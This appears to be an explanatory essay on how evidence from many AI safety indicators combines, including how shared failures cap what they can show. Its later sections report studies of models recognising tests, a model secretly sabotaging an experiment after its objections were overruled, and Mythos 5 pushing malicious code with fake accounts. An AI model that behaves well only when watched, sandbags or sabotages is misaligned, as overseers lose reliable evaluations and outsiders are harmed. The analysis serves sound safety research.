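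Five of the 16 participants did not choose the lowest option at first. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been forecasting an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that no participant believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR's original review treated this as a significant issue because the summary counted a missing response as a negative one. METR dropped the point from the updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct its report. An accurate summary would have been that, after follow-up, 15 people put the chance below 50% and one gave no direct answer.

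METR was also concerned that Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, and that employees may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form. It saw no sign of strong pressure, though it had only summaries of the exchanges. It also thought the survey's wording might have influenced answers, because the opening described the survey as a main input for "ruling out" a higher level of capability, and the table with the central question referred to abilities "we don't expect to see". METR considered both issues minor. Each makes a favourable answer somewhat more probable even if the model is capable, which brings the likelihood ratio closer to 1.

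METR is sceptical that staff can judge such a question well, partly because of its own randomised trials of how AI affects software developers' productivity. Its later survey on AI use at work, published in May 2026, gives more reason for doubt (METR, 2026). Respondents estimated on average that AI had doubled the value of their work by March of that year, and METR suspected that especially high estimates were overstated. Its own staff gave the lowest figures of any group, perhaps because they had in mind earlier findings that people misjudge how much AI speeds them up. If Anthropic's staff also tend to overrate AI, their "no" deserves more weight. The survey's wording is a reason to give it less weight, and nobody has measured either effect.

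METR also objected to the steps between the survey and the conclusion. A favourable survey answer is evidence against full automation of AI research, but the conclusion was broader. A model that cannot fully replace researchers might still speed up AI development dramatically, for instance by doing all the experiments and engineering while people choose the direction. Anthropic had also treated AI research as an early warning for automation in other sciences. METR thought this was probably right, but wanted an explicit argument for it.

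METR still accepted the verdict, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's report. By the time of the review, it also had results from its own evaluations, and Opus 4.6 had been in public use for months without any credible report that it had substantially automated a dangerous field of science. The formula for a clean search helps to explain why the absence of such reports counted for more than the survey. If a widely available model could do the work of a research team, many people would have had a reason to notice and a chance to say so, so d was probably high. Anthropic also gave METR examples of the model's mistakes and other unpublished data, which METR found meaningful but not enough without the outside evidence.

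To address these criticisms, METR suggested that Anthropic could offer an answer such as "below 1%", or let people write in any percentage. Anthropic could survey more staff, word the questions neutrally, and report how much access each person had to the model. METR also recommended tracking metrics that might give earlier warning, such as the efficiency of Anthropic's algorithms over time.

### Ten independent checks

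Weak indicators can add up quickly. In this version of the example, which uses illustrative figures, the invented developer has ten pass-or-fail checks of known strength instead of ten varied findings. The reader starts with a 20% probability that the model is unsafe, or odds of 4 to 1 that it is safe. A safe model passes each check 90% of the time and an unsafe one 45% of the time. The checks are conditionally independent.

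Each pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.90 / 0.45, or 2. One pass reduces the probability that the model is unsafe from 20% to about 11%. The ratios multiply, so five passes reduce it to about 0.8%. Ten passes multiply the odds that the model is safe by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, raising them to 4,096 to 1 and reducing the probability that it is unsafe to about 0.02%.

Many weak indicators can therefore support a strong conclusion together, and dismissing each one because it "proves little alone" does not answer the argument. This result would still fall short of some safety standards. The threshold sketched by Buhl and colleagues, combined with the invented chance of catastrophe used earlier, required a probability below 0.01% that the model is unsafe, which would take twelve passes. The calculation also depends on the checks being independent. If they are not, ten passes could provide little more evidence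 than one.

The result also depends on how often an unsafe model would pass each check, which was assumed to be 45%. If that rate is 80%, a pass has a likelihood ratio of only 1.125, and ten passes multiply the odds of safety by about 3.2, leaving a 7% probability that the model is unsafe. At a ratio of 1.01, ten passes barely change the probability, leaving it above 18%. All ten indicators point towards safety in each case, so a reader who sees only the count can't tell whether the probability that the model is unsafe is one in 4,000 or nearly one in five.

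A failed check counts for more than a passed one. Unsafe models fail 55% of the time and safe ones 10%, so a failure favours "unsafe" by 5.5 to 1. A pass favours "safe" by only 2 to 1, so one failure cancels about two and a half passes.

| Passes | Failures | Probability that the model is unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0 | 0.02% |
| 9 | 1 | 0.3% |
| 8 | 2 | 2.9% |
| 7 | 3 | 25% |
| 6 | 4 | 78% |

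Seven passes and three failures should leave the reader more worried than before the testing began. A summary that reported "seven of ten indicators favour safety" would be accurate but misleading. However, a safe model would fail at least one of the ten checks about 65% of the time, so a single failure is not strong evidence that a model is unsafe.

Taking logarithms lets the reader add instead of multiply. In base 2, each pass scores +1 and each failure about −2.5, and the total is the change in the log odds. This is a weighted tally. An ordinary tally scores every indicator as plus or minus 1, which is correct only if all the indicators are equally strong in both directions.

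### The case for many weak arguments

Outside AI, some people have defended collecting many weak arguments as a general way to think about messy questions, and their case rests on the same multiplication. In one of their examples, several weak arguments support the claim that studying a quantitative subject at university raises a person's expected earnings. Graduates of such subjects earn more on average. Well-paid jobs in finance and software require quantitative skills. A degree in a subject that attracts clever people signals intelligence to employers. Quantitative subjects give students clearer feedback on whether they are right. Conventional wisdom favours the claim, and clever people who enjoy attacking conventional wisdom seem not to have challenged it.

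Each of these arguments has an obvious reply. The graduates might have earned more anyway, because of ability or family connections. School mathematics may be enough for the well-paid jobs. Stricter marking could keep a student out of law or medical school, and conventional wisdom is often wrong. But the replies are mostly unrelated, and a sceptic needs all of them to succeed to defeat the whole case. If each of six replies has an even chance of defeating its argument, and they are independent, the chance that all six succeed is 1 in 64, or about 1.6%. Two of the replies concern marks and so are not fully independent, which is why the confidence given in the defence is lower, at about 90%.

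The 1.6% figure is the chance that all six arguments fail, not the chance that the claim is false. The claim could be true even if every argument failed, and a weak argument that survives its reply still leaves a substantial chance that the claim is false. Likelihood ratios show more clearly how the arguments add up. To go from even odds to 90%, a reader needs a combined ratio of 9, which six independent arguments supply if each has a ratio of about 1.44. One argument of that strength moves a reader from 50% to 59%. Each argument can therefore be weak, but the conclusion depends mainly on the arguments being independent.

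Defenders contrast this approach with searching for one relatively strong argument, whose conclusion may swing as new evidence affects one of its steps. If an argument has five necessary steps, each 90% likely to hold, the chance that all five hold is only 59%. A person with several separate reasons for a conclusion can lose one and keep most of their confidence.

Critics object that weak arguments often depend on one another in ways that are hard to see. An investor might notice that an industry is growing, that colleagues like it and that talented people are joining it, when a single speculative bubble explains all three. Defenders accept that this is a serious weakness and recommend using both approaches together. Critics also object that it is easy to invent weak arguments for a conclusion one already favours. Defenders reply that one can collect arguments for both sides and ask opponents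 for theirs. A stricter method is to write down four to eight separate predictions that follow from the claim before checking any of them, so that the evidence has a real chance of counting against it.

Another objection is that some claims are true if any one of several things holds, and others only if all of them do, yet a list of points for and against looks the same in both cases. Defenders reply that it is often unclear which kind of claim is at issue. This reply is weaker for AI safety, because a model is safe only if no serious pathway to harm is open. If five such pathways each have an independent 90% chance of being closed, there is a 59% chance that all five are. If new evidence cuts the figure for one pathway to 20%, the chance that all are closed falls to 13%, even though the other four are still at 90%. Favourable indicators can reinforce one another when they bear on the same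 pathway, but they cannot make up for a different pathway being open.

Critics also suspect that the few strongest arguments on a question provide most of the evidence. Defenders answer that a person can easily keep track of four to eight weak arguments, and that these are often enough to outperform a single stronger one. Both can be right, depending on the likelihood ratios. An argument with a ratio of 100 outweighs a dozen independent ones with a ratio of 1.44 each. People who have such a strong argument normally use it, so a case made entirely of weak arguments is some evidence that nobody found a strong one. This should worry a reader less if there was no strong argument to find, which may currently be the case for questions about a model's hidden aims.

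In 2014, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, described a related approach he called "cluster thinking". A cluster thinker considers what several perspectives imply about a decision and weighs them, limiting how much any uncertain perspective can affect the result. Karnofsky contrasted this with "sequence thinking", in which a person builds one model of the decision from a series of assumptions and follows it to its conclusion. He valued sequence thinking for generating ideas and exposing assumptions, but trusted cluster thinking more for deciding what to do.

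Probability justifies limiting how much each perspective can count. Suppose an argument appears to give a likelihood ratio of 1,000 in favour of safety, but has a one in ten chance of resting on a mistake that would produce its favourable finding whether or not the model is safe. An unsafe model would then produce the finding slightly more than 10% of the time, so the true ratio is just under 10. Raising the apparent ratio above 1,000 barely changes this. A second argument with the same limit and an independent chance of error would raise the combined ratio to nearly 100. When the possibility of a basic mistake limits how strong one argument can be, adding a different argument therefore helps more than refining the first.

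The approach needs care when the danger comes from a single pathway. Karnofsky was largely concerned with speculative calculations in which an enormous possible benefit outweighs every other consideration, and limiting their influence is a sensible defence against error. But applying the same limit to a risk assessment would allow several reassuring perspectives to outweigh one well-founded account of how a catastrophe could occur.

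### Equal weights

A developer who doesn't know how strong each indicator is might give them all the same weight. The psychologist Robyn Dawes found good evidence for doing so in a 1979 paper, *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*. He took problems in which people predict an outcome from several scores, such as a student's later success from test results and earlier grades. His simplest method was to put the scores on a common scale, reverse any for which a higher value predicted a lower outcome, and add them up. This method requires only the direction of each predictor, which is what people know about a directional indicator.

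Dawes compared the results with predictions from human judges and from a statistical model that fitted the best weight for each score and then applied those weights to new cases. The figures below are correlations between prediction and outcome, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one.

| What was predicted | Human judges | Equal weights | Fitted weights, new cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
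| Whether patients were neurotic or psychotic | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Graduate students' grades, judges at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Graduate students' grades, judges at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Equal weights predicted better than the judges every time, and better than the fitted weights on everything except diagnosing patients. Fitted weights partly reflect chance patterns in the cases used to calculate them, and when there are few cases, the resulting error can outweigh the benefit of fitting. When the predictors are positively correlated with one another, moderate changes in their weights also make little difference to who ranks near the top.

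Dawes's results are a good reason to distrust an expert's overall impression of ten findings. Adding the findings up might well do better. But Dawes measured correlation, which shows whether people with higher scores tended to have better outcomes. To turn a score into a probability, we have to check how often people with that score succeeded. Dawes had data on students and patients whose outcomes were known, but no comparable collection of safe and unsafe frontier models exists.

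Equal weighting may therefore help a developer judge which of two models looks safer, provided that every indicator points in the right direction and the models' scores differ, which they won't if both models pass all ten checks. The developer cannot use the scores to determine whether the better model's risk is below one in a thousand or one in ten million.

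## What shared causes do to a set of agreeing indicators

Ten independent passes reduced the probability that the invented model is unsafe from 20% to about 0.02%, because an unsafe model would have had to get lucky ten separate times. Suppose instead that one unsafe model in ten has a property that defeats all the checks together, such as an ability to recognise tests. The other nine in ten still pass each check 45% of the time. (The figures remain illustrative.)

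Suppose too that a model with this property passes each check as often as a safe model does, which is 90% of the time. A safe model then passes n checks in a row with probability 0.9ⁿ, and an unsafe one with probability 0.1 × 0.9ⁿ + 0.9 × 0.45ⁿ. Dividing the first by the second gives the joint likelihood ratio:

1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5ⁿ).

The likelihood ratio in favor of the model being safe is 7.8 after five passes and 9.9 after ten, whereas independent checks would have given 32 and 1,024. The ratio never exceeds 10. The probability that the model is unsafe falls to about 2.5% after ten passes and would be almost the same after a thousand.

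The reader initially put the probability that the model was unsafe at 20%. A tenth of that, or 2 percentage points, was for an unsafe model that could defeat the checks. Ten passes remove nearly all of the other 18 points but leave these 2 unchanged. That leaves about 2 points for "unsafe" against 80 for "safe", so the probability that the model is unsafe is now about 2.4%.

### The ceiling

The same reasoning works for any set of indicators. Write c for the probability that an unsafe model has the shared failure, and suppose that such a model would produce the favourable results at least as often as a safe one. Then

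P(all favourable | unsafe) ≥ c × P(all favourable | safe),

so the joint likelihood ratio can be at most 1/c. This holds however many indicators there are, however strong each one looks alone, and whatever other dependence exists between them.

The ceiling matters most when a decision requires great confidence. To get from a 20% probability that the model is unsafe to below 0.01%, as in the earlier threshold example, a reader needs a joint ratio of about 2,500. The reader must then believe that fewer than one unsafe model in 2,500 could defeat the whole set of indicators. Favourable results can't support that belief, because a model that defeated the indicators would produce the same results.

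A low prior probability that a model is unsafe doesn't raise the ceiling, because c is the share of unsafe models, not of all models, that could fool the tests. Suppose a reader thinks only 1% of models are unsafe, but that half of those could fool the tests. Then only one model in 200 is both unsafe and deceptive, but c is still 0.5, so the whole set of tests can't give a ratio above 2.

A developer can also use the ceiling to decide what evidence to gather next. After ten passes, passing an eleventh check that is subject to the same shared failure raises the ratio only from 9.91 to 9.96, while passing an equally strong check that the shared failure doesn't affect raises it to nearly 20. Evidence that halved c would raise the ratio by about as much.

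### When a perfect record lowers confidence

Now suppose an unsafe model with the shared failure passes every check. The joint ratio becomes 0.9ⁿ / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.45ⁿ), which rises and then falls as n increases.

| Passes in a row | Independent checks | Shared failure, passing as often as a safe model | Shared failure, never failing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 8 | 4.7 | 4.0 |
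| 5 | 32 | 7.8 | 5.1 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 9.9 | 3.5 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 10.0 | 1.2 |

A safe model fails one check in ten, so it passes twenty in a row only 12% of the time. The longer the unbroken run, the more likely it is that the shared failure explains it rather than safety. After 22 passes, the likelihood ratio for safety drops below 1, and the run becomes slight evidence that the model is unsafe.

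Nine passes and one failure would have been more reassuring than ten passes. The ratio would have been about 103 instead of 3.5, because the failure rules out a model that defeats every check.

*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) analyses this effect in settings from archaeology to cryptography. Its simplest example is an invented Roman pot, equally likely to have come from Britain or Italy. A laboratory test detects a trace element found in British clay, and it is wrong 30% of the time. But 1% of pots came from makers who added the element themselves, and these test positive 90% of the time wherever they were made. Confidence in a British origin peaks at about 95% after five positive tests. It then falls back towards 50%, reaching about 62% after twenty, because a long run of positives makes it more likely that the pot came from one of the unusual makers.

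They then turned to police line-ups. Using published experiments, they assumed that a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. In a biased line-up, for instance one where the suspect is conspicuous, 90% of witnesses pick the suspect regardless of guilt. If 1% of line-ups are biased and the suspect has a 50% prior chance of being guilty, confidence in guilt starts to fall after three unanimous witnesses and never reaches 95%. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence of guilt than three.

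Under ancient Jewish law, the Sanhedrin, which tried most capital crimes with 23 judges, acquitted a defendant if all the judges found him guilty. Gunn and colleagues modelled the court using modern estimates of how often juries err, and assumed that in a biased trial each judge votes to convict 95% of the time. If 1% of trials are biased, the probability of guilt in their model is about 59% after a unanimous vote to convict, but more than 99.9% after a vote of 18 to 5 to convict. They caution that the exact probabilities are unlikely to be right, since real judges talk to one another.

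Their cryptographic example has the same kind of ceiling. Many security protocols need prime numbers, and a computer can check that a number is prime by running the Rabin–Miller test many times. Each round accepts a non-prime at most a quarter of the time, so 64 rounds should reduce the chance of error to 2⁻¹²⁸. But a stray cosmic ray can flip one bit of the program and make it accept non-primes every time. Gunn and colleagues estimated the chance of this at 2.6 × 10⁻¹³ for code that has spent a month in memory, which is more than 2⁸⁰ times the intended error rate. Running more rounds can't reduce this risk, but using memory that detects and corrects its own errors can.

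A perfect record lowers confidence only if the shared failure would produce it more reliably than a true claim would. If safe models almost never fail the checks, a long unbroken run is what a safe model should produce, and the shared failure only limits how high confidence can rise. A perfect record is more suspicious on difficult tests, which even a good model should sometimes fail. The fall in confidence may also be temporary. Gunn and colleagues point out that if the contaminated test still slightly distinguishes British pots from Italian ones, confidence dips and then rises again as results accumulate.

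### How many measurements ten correlated ones are worth

Measurements can be dependent because a rare failure would invalidate all of them, or because several always share a mild error, such as when a grader is a little too generous to some models. Statisticians can express the effect of this shared error as an effective number of independent measurements.

Suppose each of n tests gives a score with error variance σ², and the errors in any two scores have correlation r. The variance of the average score is then σ²(1 + (n − 1)r) / n. An average of m independent scores would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives

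m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

Ten tests at r = 0.3 are therefore worth 10 / 3.7, or 2.7 independent ones. As n grows, m approaches 1/r.

| Correlation between errors | Worth of 10 tests | Worth of 100 tests | Limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

The loss is larger when measured in likelihood ratios, because they multiply. Suppose the errors are normally distributed, safe and unsafe models' average scores differ by one standard deviation on every test, and a model scores exactly the safe average on all ten. The joint likelihood ratio in favor of safety is about 148 if the errors are independent, but about 3.9 if r = 0.3.

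The formula holds only if every test has the same error variance, every pair of tests has the same correlation, and safe and unsafe models differ by the same amount on every test. The correlation is between the tests' errors, so it must be measured among safe models alone or unsafe models alone. In a mixture of the two, good tests would agree even if their errors were unrelated. The effective number captures all the evidence in the scores only if the errors are also normally distributed, with the same spread and correlation for safe and unsafe models.

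That last condition fails badly when the dependence comes from a rare shared failure. In the ten checks with a 10% shared failure, an affected unsafe model passes as often as a safe one, yet the correlation between any two checks is only about 0.07 among unsafe models and zero among safe ones. Putting 0.07 into the formula makes the ten checks equivalent to about six independent ones, for a joint ratio of roughly 64, but the true ratio is 9.9. A developer could measure the correlations between its tests accurately, find that they are small, and still overestimate the evidence sixfold, because the rare cases in which all the checks fail together barely affect the average correlation.

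### A favourable result that counts against the claim

Correlation can also reverse the direction of an indicator. Suppose one automated grader marks two tests, a demanding test of honesty and an easy test of politeness. Measured in standard deviations, safe models score 2 points higher than unsafe ones on honesty and 0.5 points higher on politeness. The grader is more generous to some models than to others, so the errors in the two scores have a correlation of 0.5. For simplicity, let unsafe models average 0 on both tests, and let the errors be normal. (This example is invented.)

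Suppose a model scores 2 for honesty and 1 for politeness. The honesty score alone gives a ratio of 7.4 in favour of safety, and the politeness score alone gives about 1.5. If the errors were independent, the joint ratio would be about 10.8. With the shared grader, it is 6.3, which is lower than the ratio for honesty alone, so adding the good politeness score weakens the case for safety.

An unsafe model was expected to score 0 for honesty, so if it scored 2, the grader was probably generous. About half of that error should carry over to the politeness test, so the model should score about 1 there. A safe model could score 2 for honesty without a generous grader, and should then score about 0.5 for politeness. The actual politeness score was 1, which fits an unsafe model better.

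If the two tests separate safe from unsafe models by d₁ and d₂ standard deviations, the correct weight on the second score is proportional to d₂ − r × d₁. Here that is 0.5 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5, and the full weights are 2.33 for honesty and −0.67 for politeness. The politeness test is still useful, mainly as a check on the grader, because the two scores together separate safe from unsafe models slightly better than the honesty score alone.

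This undermines the equal-weights method, because an indicator that favours safety on its own may count against safety once the reader has seen a stronger indicator with the same source of error. In that case, a developer who lists both indicators as favourable is wrong about what the weaker one adds, even though each is favourable on its own.

### Does varied evidence confirm more?

When indicators share causes, the natural response is to seek evidence from different sources. Philosophers call the principle behind this the variety-of-evidence thesis: other things being equal, more varied evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly. But Bovens and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, built a model in which the thesis sometimes fails.

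In a simplified version of that model, an instrument is reliable with probability t, and then always reports the truth. Otherwise it is a randomiser that gives a positive report with probability a, whatever the truth is. Suppose t and a are both 0.2. One positive report then has a likelihood ratio of 0.36 / 0.16, or 2.25. Two positive reports have a combined ratio of 2.25², or about 5.1, if they come from separate instruments, and 7.25 if they come from the same instrument used twice.

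The single instrument provides stronger support because a randomiser would probably have given conflicting reports. When the reports agree, the investigator has more reason to think the instrument reliable, and so to believe both reports. This advantage outweighs the benefit of a second instrument whenever (1 − a)(1 − t) is greater than one half, which requires the investigator to distrust the instruments and expect unreliable ones to give mostly negative reports.

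Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objected that unreliable sources in science seldom behave like randomisers. An economist who calculates the same correlation twice from the same data will get the same answer twice, even if the data have nothing to do with the hypothesis. Claveau also discusses the OPERA experiment, which in 2011 appeared to detect neutrinos travelling faster than light. Physicists suspected a systematic error, and the same result from an identical rerun would not have persuaded them, since the error would have recurred. The ICARUS experiment was more useful because it had its own detector, although it shared the neutrino beam. A fault in OPERA's equipment turned out to have caused the anomaly.

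Claveau therefore replaced the randomiser with a source that has a fixed bias and always gives the same report. A second report from the same source then adds nothing, so the ratio in the example above stays at 2.25, while two separate sources still give 5.1. In this version, two fully independent sources always give stronger evidence than one source used twice.

Which of these models fits better depends on how the source might fail. Repeating an AI evaluation with new random samples guards against a result that came from chance. But the repeat helps little if the concern is that the questions or the grader are wrong, and Claveau's model describes that case better.

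Sources can also be partly independent, and Claveau found exceptions to the thesis in such cases. Making two sources slightly more independent could weaken the confirmation, but only if the investigator thought each source less than about 18% likely to be reliable. In some of these cases, a second agreeing report lowered the probability of the hypothesis, because it suggested that both sources had the same favourable bias. Landes (2020), in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence*, argued that Claveau's measure of partial independence was inconsistent and proposed a simpler one, under which these exceptions disappear. Landes did not consider the thesis vindicated, because the failures that Bovens and Hartmann found remain. Osimani and Landes, in *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, also found failures with more realistic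 instruments, where reliable ones sometimes err and unreliable ones tend to give positive reports but don't always do so.

Claveau and Grenier's *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* gives a more troubling exception, because it doesn't require distrust of the sources. The paper distinguishes between using a different source and testing a different consequence of the hypothesis. One of its numerical examples, put in medical terms, involves a patient with a 50% chance of having a disease. The disease produces each of two signs in a third of sick people, and the signs almost never occur in healthy people. A laboratory is 75% likely to be reliable, and if it isn't, there is a one in three chance that it reports every sign as present. A positive report on one sign raises the probability of disease to 79%. A second positive report on the same sign leaves it at 79%, but a positive report on the other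 sign from the same laboratory lowers it to 67%.

The more varied evidence is weaker because even among sick patients, only about one in nine would have both signs. Two positive reports are so better explained by a laboratory that always reports a positive result, and the probability that the laboratory is biased in this way rises from 8% before any test to 67% after both. If a different laboratory tested for each sign, one laboratory's bias could not explain both reports.

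Claveau and Grenier conclude that the thesis is at best a rule of thumb with exceptions. More variety helped in most of the combinations of values they examined, but nobody knows how often real cases resemble the combinations where it didn't. The example is a warning about a common kind of safety evidence, in which a developer gets seemingly varied results by testing a model for many different signs of good behaviour with the same method. If even a safe model would be unlikely to show all the signs, finding them all casts doubt on the method.

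### Two arguments for one safety claim

Engineers often build critical systems with two differently designed channels, so that one can work if the other fails. In *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, Bloomfield and Littlewood asked whether diverse arguments could increase confidence in a system in a similar way. A safety argument of this kind has several "legs", each supporting the claim separately.

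Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, examined an idealised case in which the claim is that a software-based safety system fails less than once in every 1,000 times it is needed. In the testing leg, engineers run the system thousands of times and see no failures. In the verification leg, they prove that the software meets its specification. The testing leg relies on an oracle, which decides whether each test output is correct, and the verification leg relies on the specification. Either the oracle or the specification could be faulty. Littlewood and Wright assumed pessimistically that a faulty oracle never reports a failure, and that any system passes verification against a faulty specification. They also expected the two faults to occur together, since someone who misunderstands what the system should do may get both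 wrong.

They represented an expert's beliefs as a Bayesian network, a diagram of which variables depend directly on which others, with probabilities attached. They then derived a formula for the doubt (the probability that the claim is false) that remains after both legs succeed. In one example, the expert is 80% sure of the oracle and 80% sure of the specification, and thinks faults in them tend to occur together. Verification alone leaves a doubt of 0.12, and 4,602 tests without a failure leave 0.074. Both together leave 0.062, so adding a mathematical proof to the tests removes only about a sixth of the doubt left by testing.

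Under other prior beliefs, passing tests can make the expert less confident in the claim. In one case, 17,921 tests without a failure reduce the expert's confidence from more than 99.5% to about 67%. The tests also raise the expert's estimate of the probability that the oracle is faulty from about 0.6% to 47%. A faulty oracle makes a faulty specification more likely, and therefore a bad system.

Adding a second leg can also lower confidence even when each leg raises it alone. In another case, the expert starts 80% confident. Successful verification alone raises this to 96.6%, and 10,006 clean tests alone raise it to 99.96%, but the two together raise it to only 96.7%. The expert's beliefs imply that a system would pass verification less than 1% of the time if the specification were correct and always if it were faulty, so passing is a strong sign of a faulty specification.

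Littlewood and Wright acknowledge that some of the beliefs behind these cases look unrealistic, and they take no position on whether such reversals occur when experts assess real systems. They also found that clean tests cannot reduce confidence in a claim that the system never fails, because a perfect system always produces clean tests. But a system that fails less than once in 1,000 times might well show a failure in 17,921 tests, so a faulty oracle could be a better explanation for a clean record.

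Adding a second argument differs from adding a diverse second channel to a safety system. If either of two channels can keep a system safe, the pair is always at least as reliable as the better channel. But a second argument can change what a person believes about the assumptions behind the first.

A second leg can still help a great deal. In the most favourable example that Littlewood and Wright describe, each leg alone leaves a doubt of 0.12 and the two together leave 0.045. (Multiplying the doubts, as if the legs were independent, would have given 0.014.) But in that example the oracle is more likely to be right when the specification is wrong (71%) than when the specification is right (38%), which is the opposite of the association they expect in practice. If the association is equally strong in the expected direction, their formula gives doubts of 0.12 and 0.13 for the separate legs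 but about 0.09 for the pair, twice the earlier figure. A reader therefore cannot work out how strong the two arguments are together from the strength of each alone.

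## Where AI safety indicators depend on each other

An unsafe model that recognised tests could still produce several of the invented developer's ten findings. It could answer truthfully in the honesty test, behave well for the visiting specialists, fail the concealment tasks on purpose and give the outside evaluator nothing to object to. These findings look independent because they come from different tests and people. Their combined value as evidence depends on how likely an unsafe model is to be able to recognise tests. Researchers have begun to measure this ability, along with other causes that link the indicators.

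### Recognising a test

Researchers can look for evaluation awareness in what a model writes while it works, in its answers when they ask what the task was for, or in its internal activity. These methods give very different results. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tried the first two at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). In simulated cybersecurity tasks, Claude Mythos 5 wrote in only 2% of runs that it might be in an alignment test. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the evaluation was for, it mentioned alignment in 45% of its answers. The 2% figure misses any suspicion the model did not write down, and the 45% figure may include guesses it made only because the researchers asked.

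Models also differ in how often they write that their situation might be an evaluation. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, placed models in a fictional AI laboratory whose staff had overruled the model's objections to an experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote this in 12 of 20 runs and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 5 of 20. No model from another developer did so more than twice.

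A model may also suspect that its surroundings are simulated without thinking that anyone is testing its alignment. GPT-6 Astra stated that the results of its actions were fabricated in 89% of AISI's runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 24%, and the other models in fewer than 10%. Järviniemi and colleagues count this suspicion separately because a model that thinks nobody can get hurt may behave worse than it would in real use, whereas a model that thinks its alignment is being tested may behave better.

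*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) measured awareness from the internal activity of six models with publicly available parameters. The study reused 16 pairs of prompts from earlier work by Hua and colleagues. One prompt in each pair told the model it was talking to a real user, and the other told it that it was talking to an AI evaluator. The study then used the difference in internal activity between the two to score new prompts. At each model's best layer, the score correctly ranked a random pair of one benchmark question and one ordinary user's message more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But an AI judge found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's outputs, and the internal score barely predicted which outputs would contain one, with correlations below 0.19.

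That low correlation partly reflects how rarely the models mentioned a test. If only 6% of outputs contain a sign of awareness, even a perfect internal score can reach a rank correlation of only about 0.41, and for the model that showed the fewest signs the maximum is about 0.07. The experiment therefore can't show that internal and written awareness are unrelated. But it does give a reason not to assume that a model is unaware of a test because it doesn't mention one, since all six models distinguished the two kinds of prompt internally but rarely mentioned a test.

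Researchers can test more directly whether a model's awareness of evaluation matters by changing that awareness. Heidari and colleagues made models mention tests more often by pushing their internal activity in the "evaluation" direction. Pushing it the other way did not consistently reduce such mentions, which were already rare. In 2025, Hua and colleagues trained a model to write code in a particular style only when under evaluation. They then altered its internal activity, using a signal taken from the model before that training, and it wrote as if in ordinary use even when the prompt indicated a test. Because they had trained this difference into the model themselves, they could check that the method had recovered the right behaviour.

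Two other experiments that year looked at misbehaviour nobody had planted. Anthropic suppressed internal signals of evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that misaligned behaviour became more common in some tests, although it still considered the model better aligned than its predecessors. Schoen and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained OpenAI's o3 model against covert actions, and the rate of these actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model more often reasoned about being tested, and the researchers found that such reasoning made covert actions rarer, so they could not rule out that awareness explained part of the fall.

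Models that suspect they are being tested do not always behave better. In the invented laboratory, only Gemini 3.1 Pro repeatedly sabotaged the experiment in secret. It did so in 7 of the 12 runs where it mentioned a possible evaluation and in 4 of the other 8. Lynch and colleagues rightly treat this small difference as weak evidence in either direction, but the runs give no sign that suspecting a test restrained the model.

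Evaluation awareness could also undermine the tests of covert capabilities, on which much of Anthropic's argument depends. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview could probably tell that its secret-keeping tasks were evaluations, so it might have done badly on purpose. To check whether reluctance to do harm had lowered the score, the company tested a version trained to comply with harmful requests. That version did slightly worse, which suggests that this reluctance was not the cause, but the test could not rule out other motives for doing badly.

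### Why newer models attacked less

The same difficulty lies behind a dispute over whether Anthropic's newer models are better aligned or merely better at noticing tests. In July 2026, AISI gave Mythos 5 capture-the-flag exercises with real internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to an unrelated developer's software project and used fake accounts to press for its approval. The developer never accepted the code. (This was a separate incident from the malicious package that Mythos 5 uploaded in Anthropic's own testing.)

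Järviniemi and colleagues then built 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios and ran eight models through each several times. They recorded how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and the main reasons it gave when it did not.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reasons given for not doing so |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
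| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |

Anthropic and AISI both found that the newer Claude models behaved much better than Mythos 5. Anthropic suggests that improved alignment training may have contributed, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). AISI says it cannot confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment, because the newer models were also much more aware that they were in an alignment evaluation. The two positions are compatible, since training may have improved both the models' values and their ability to spot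 a test.

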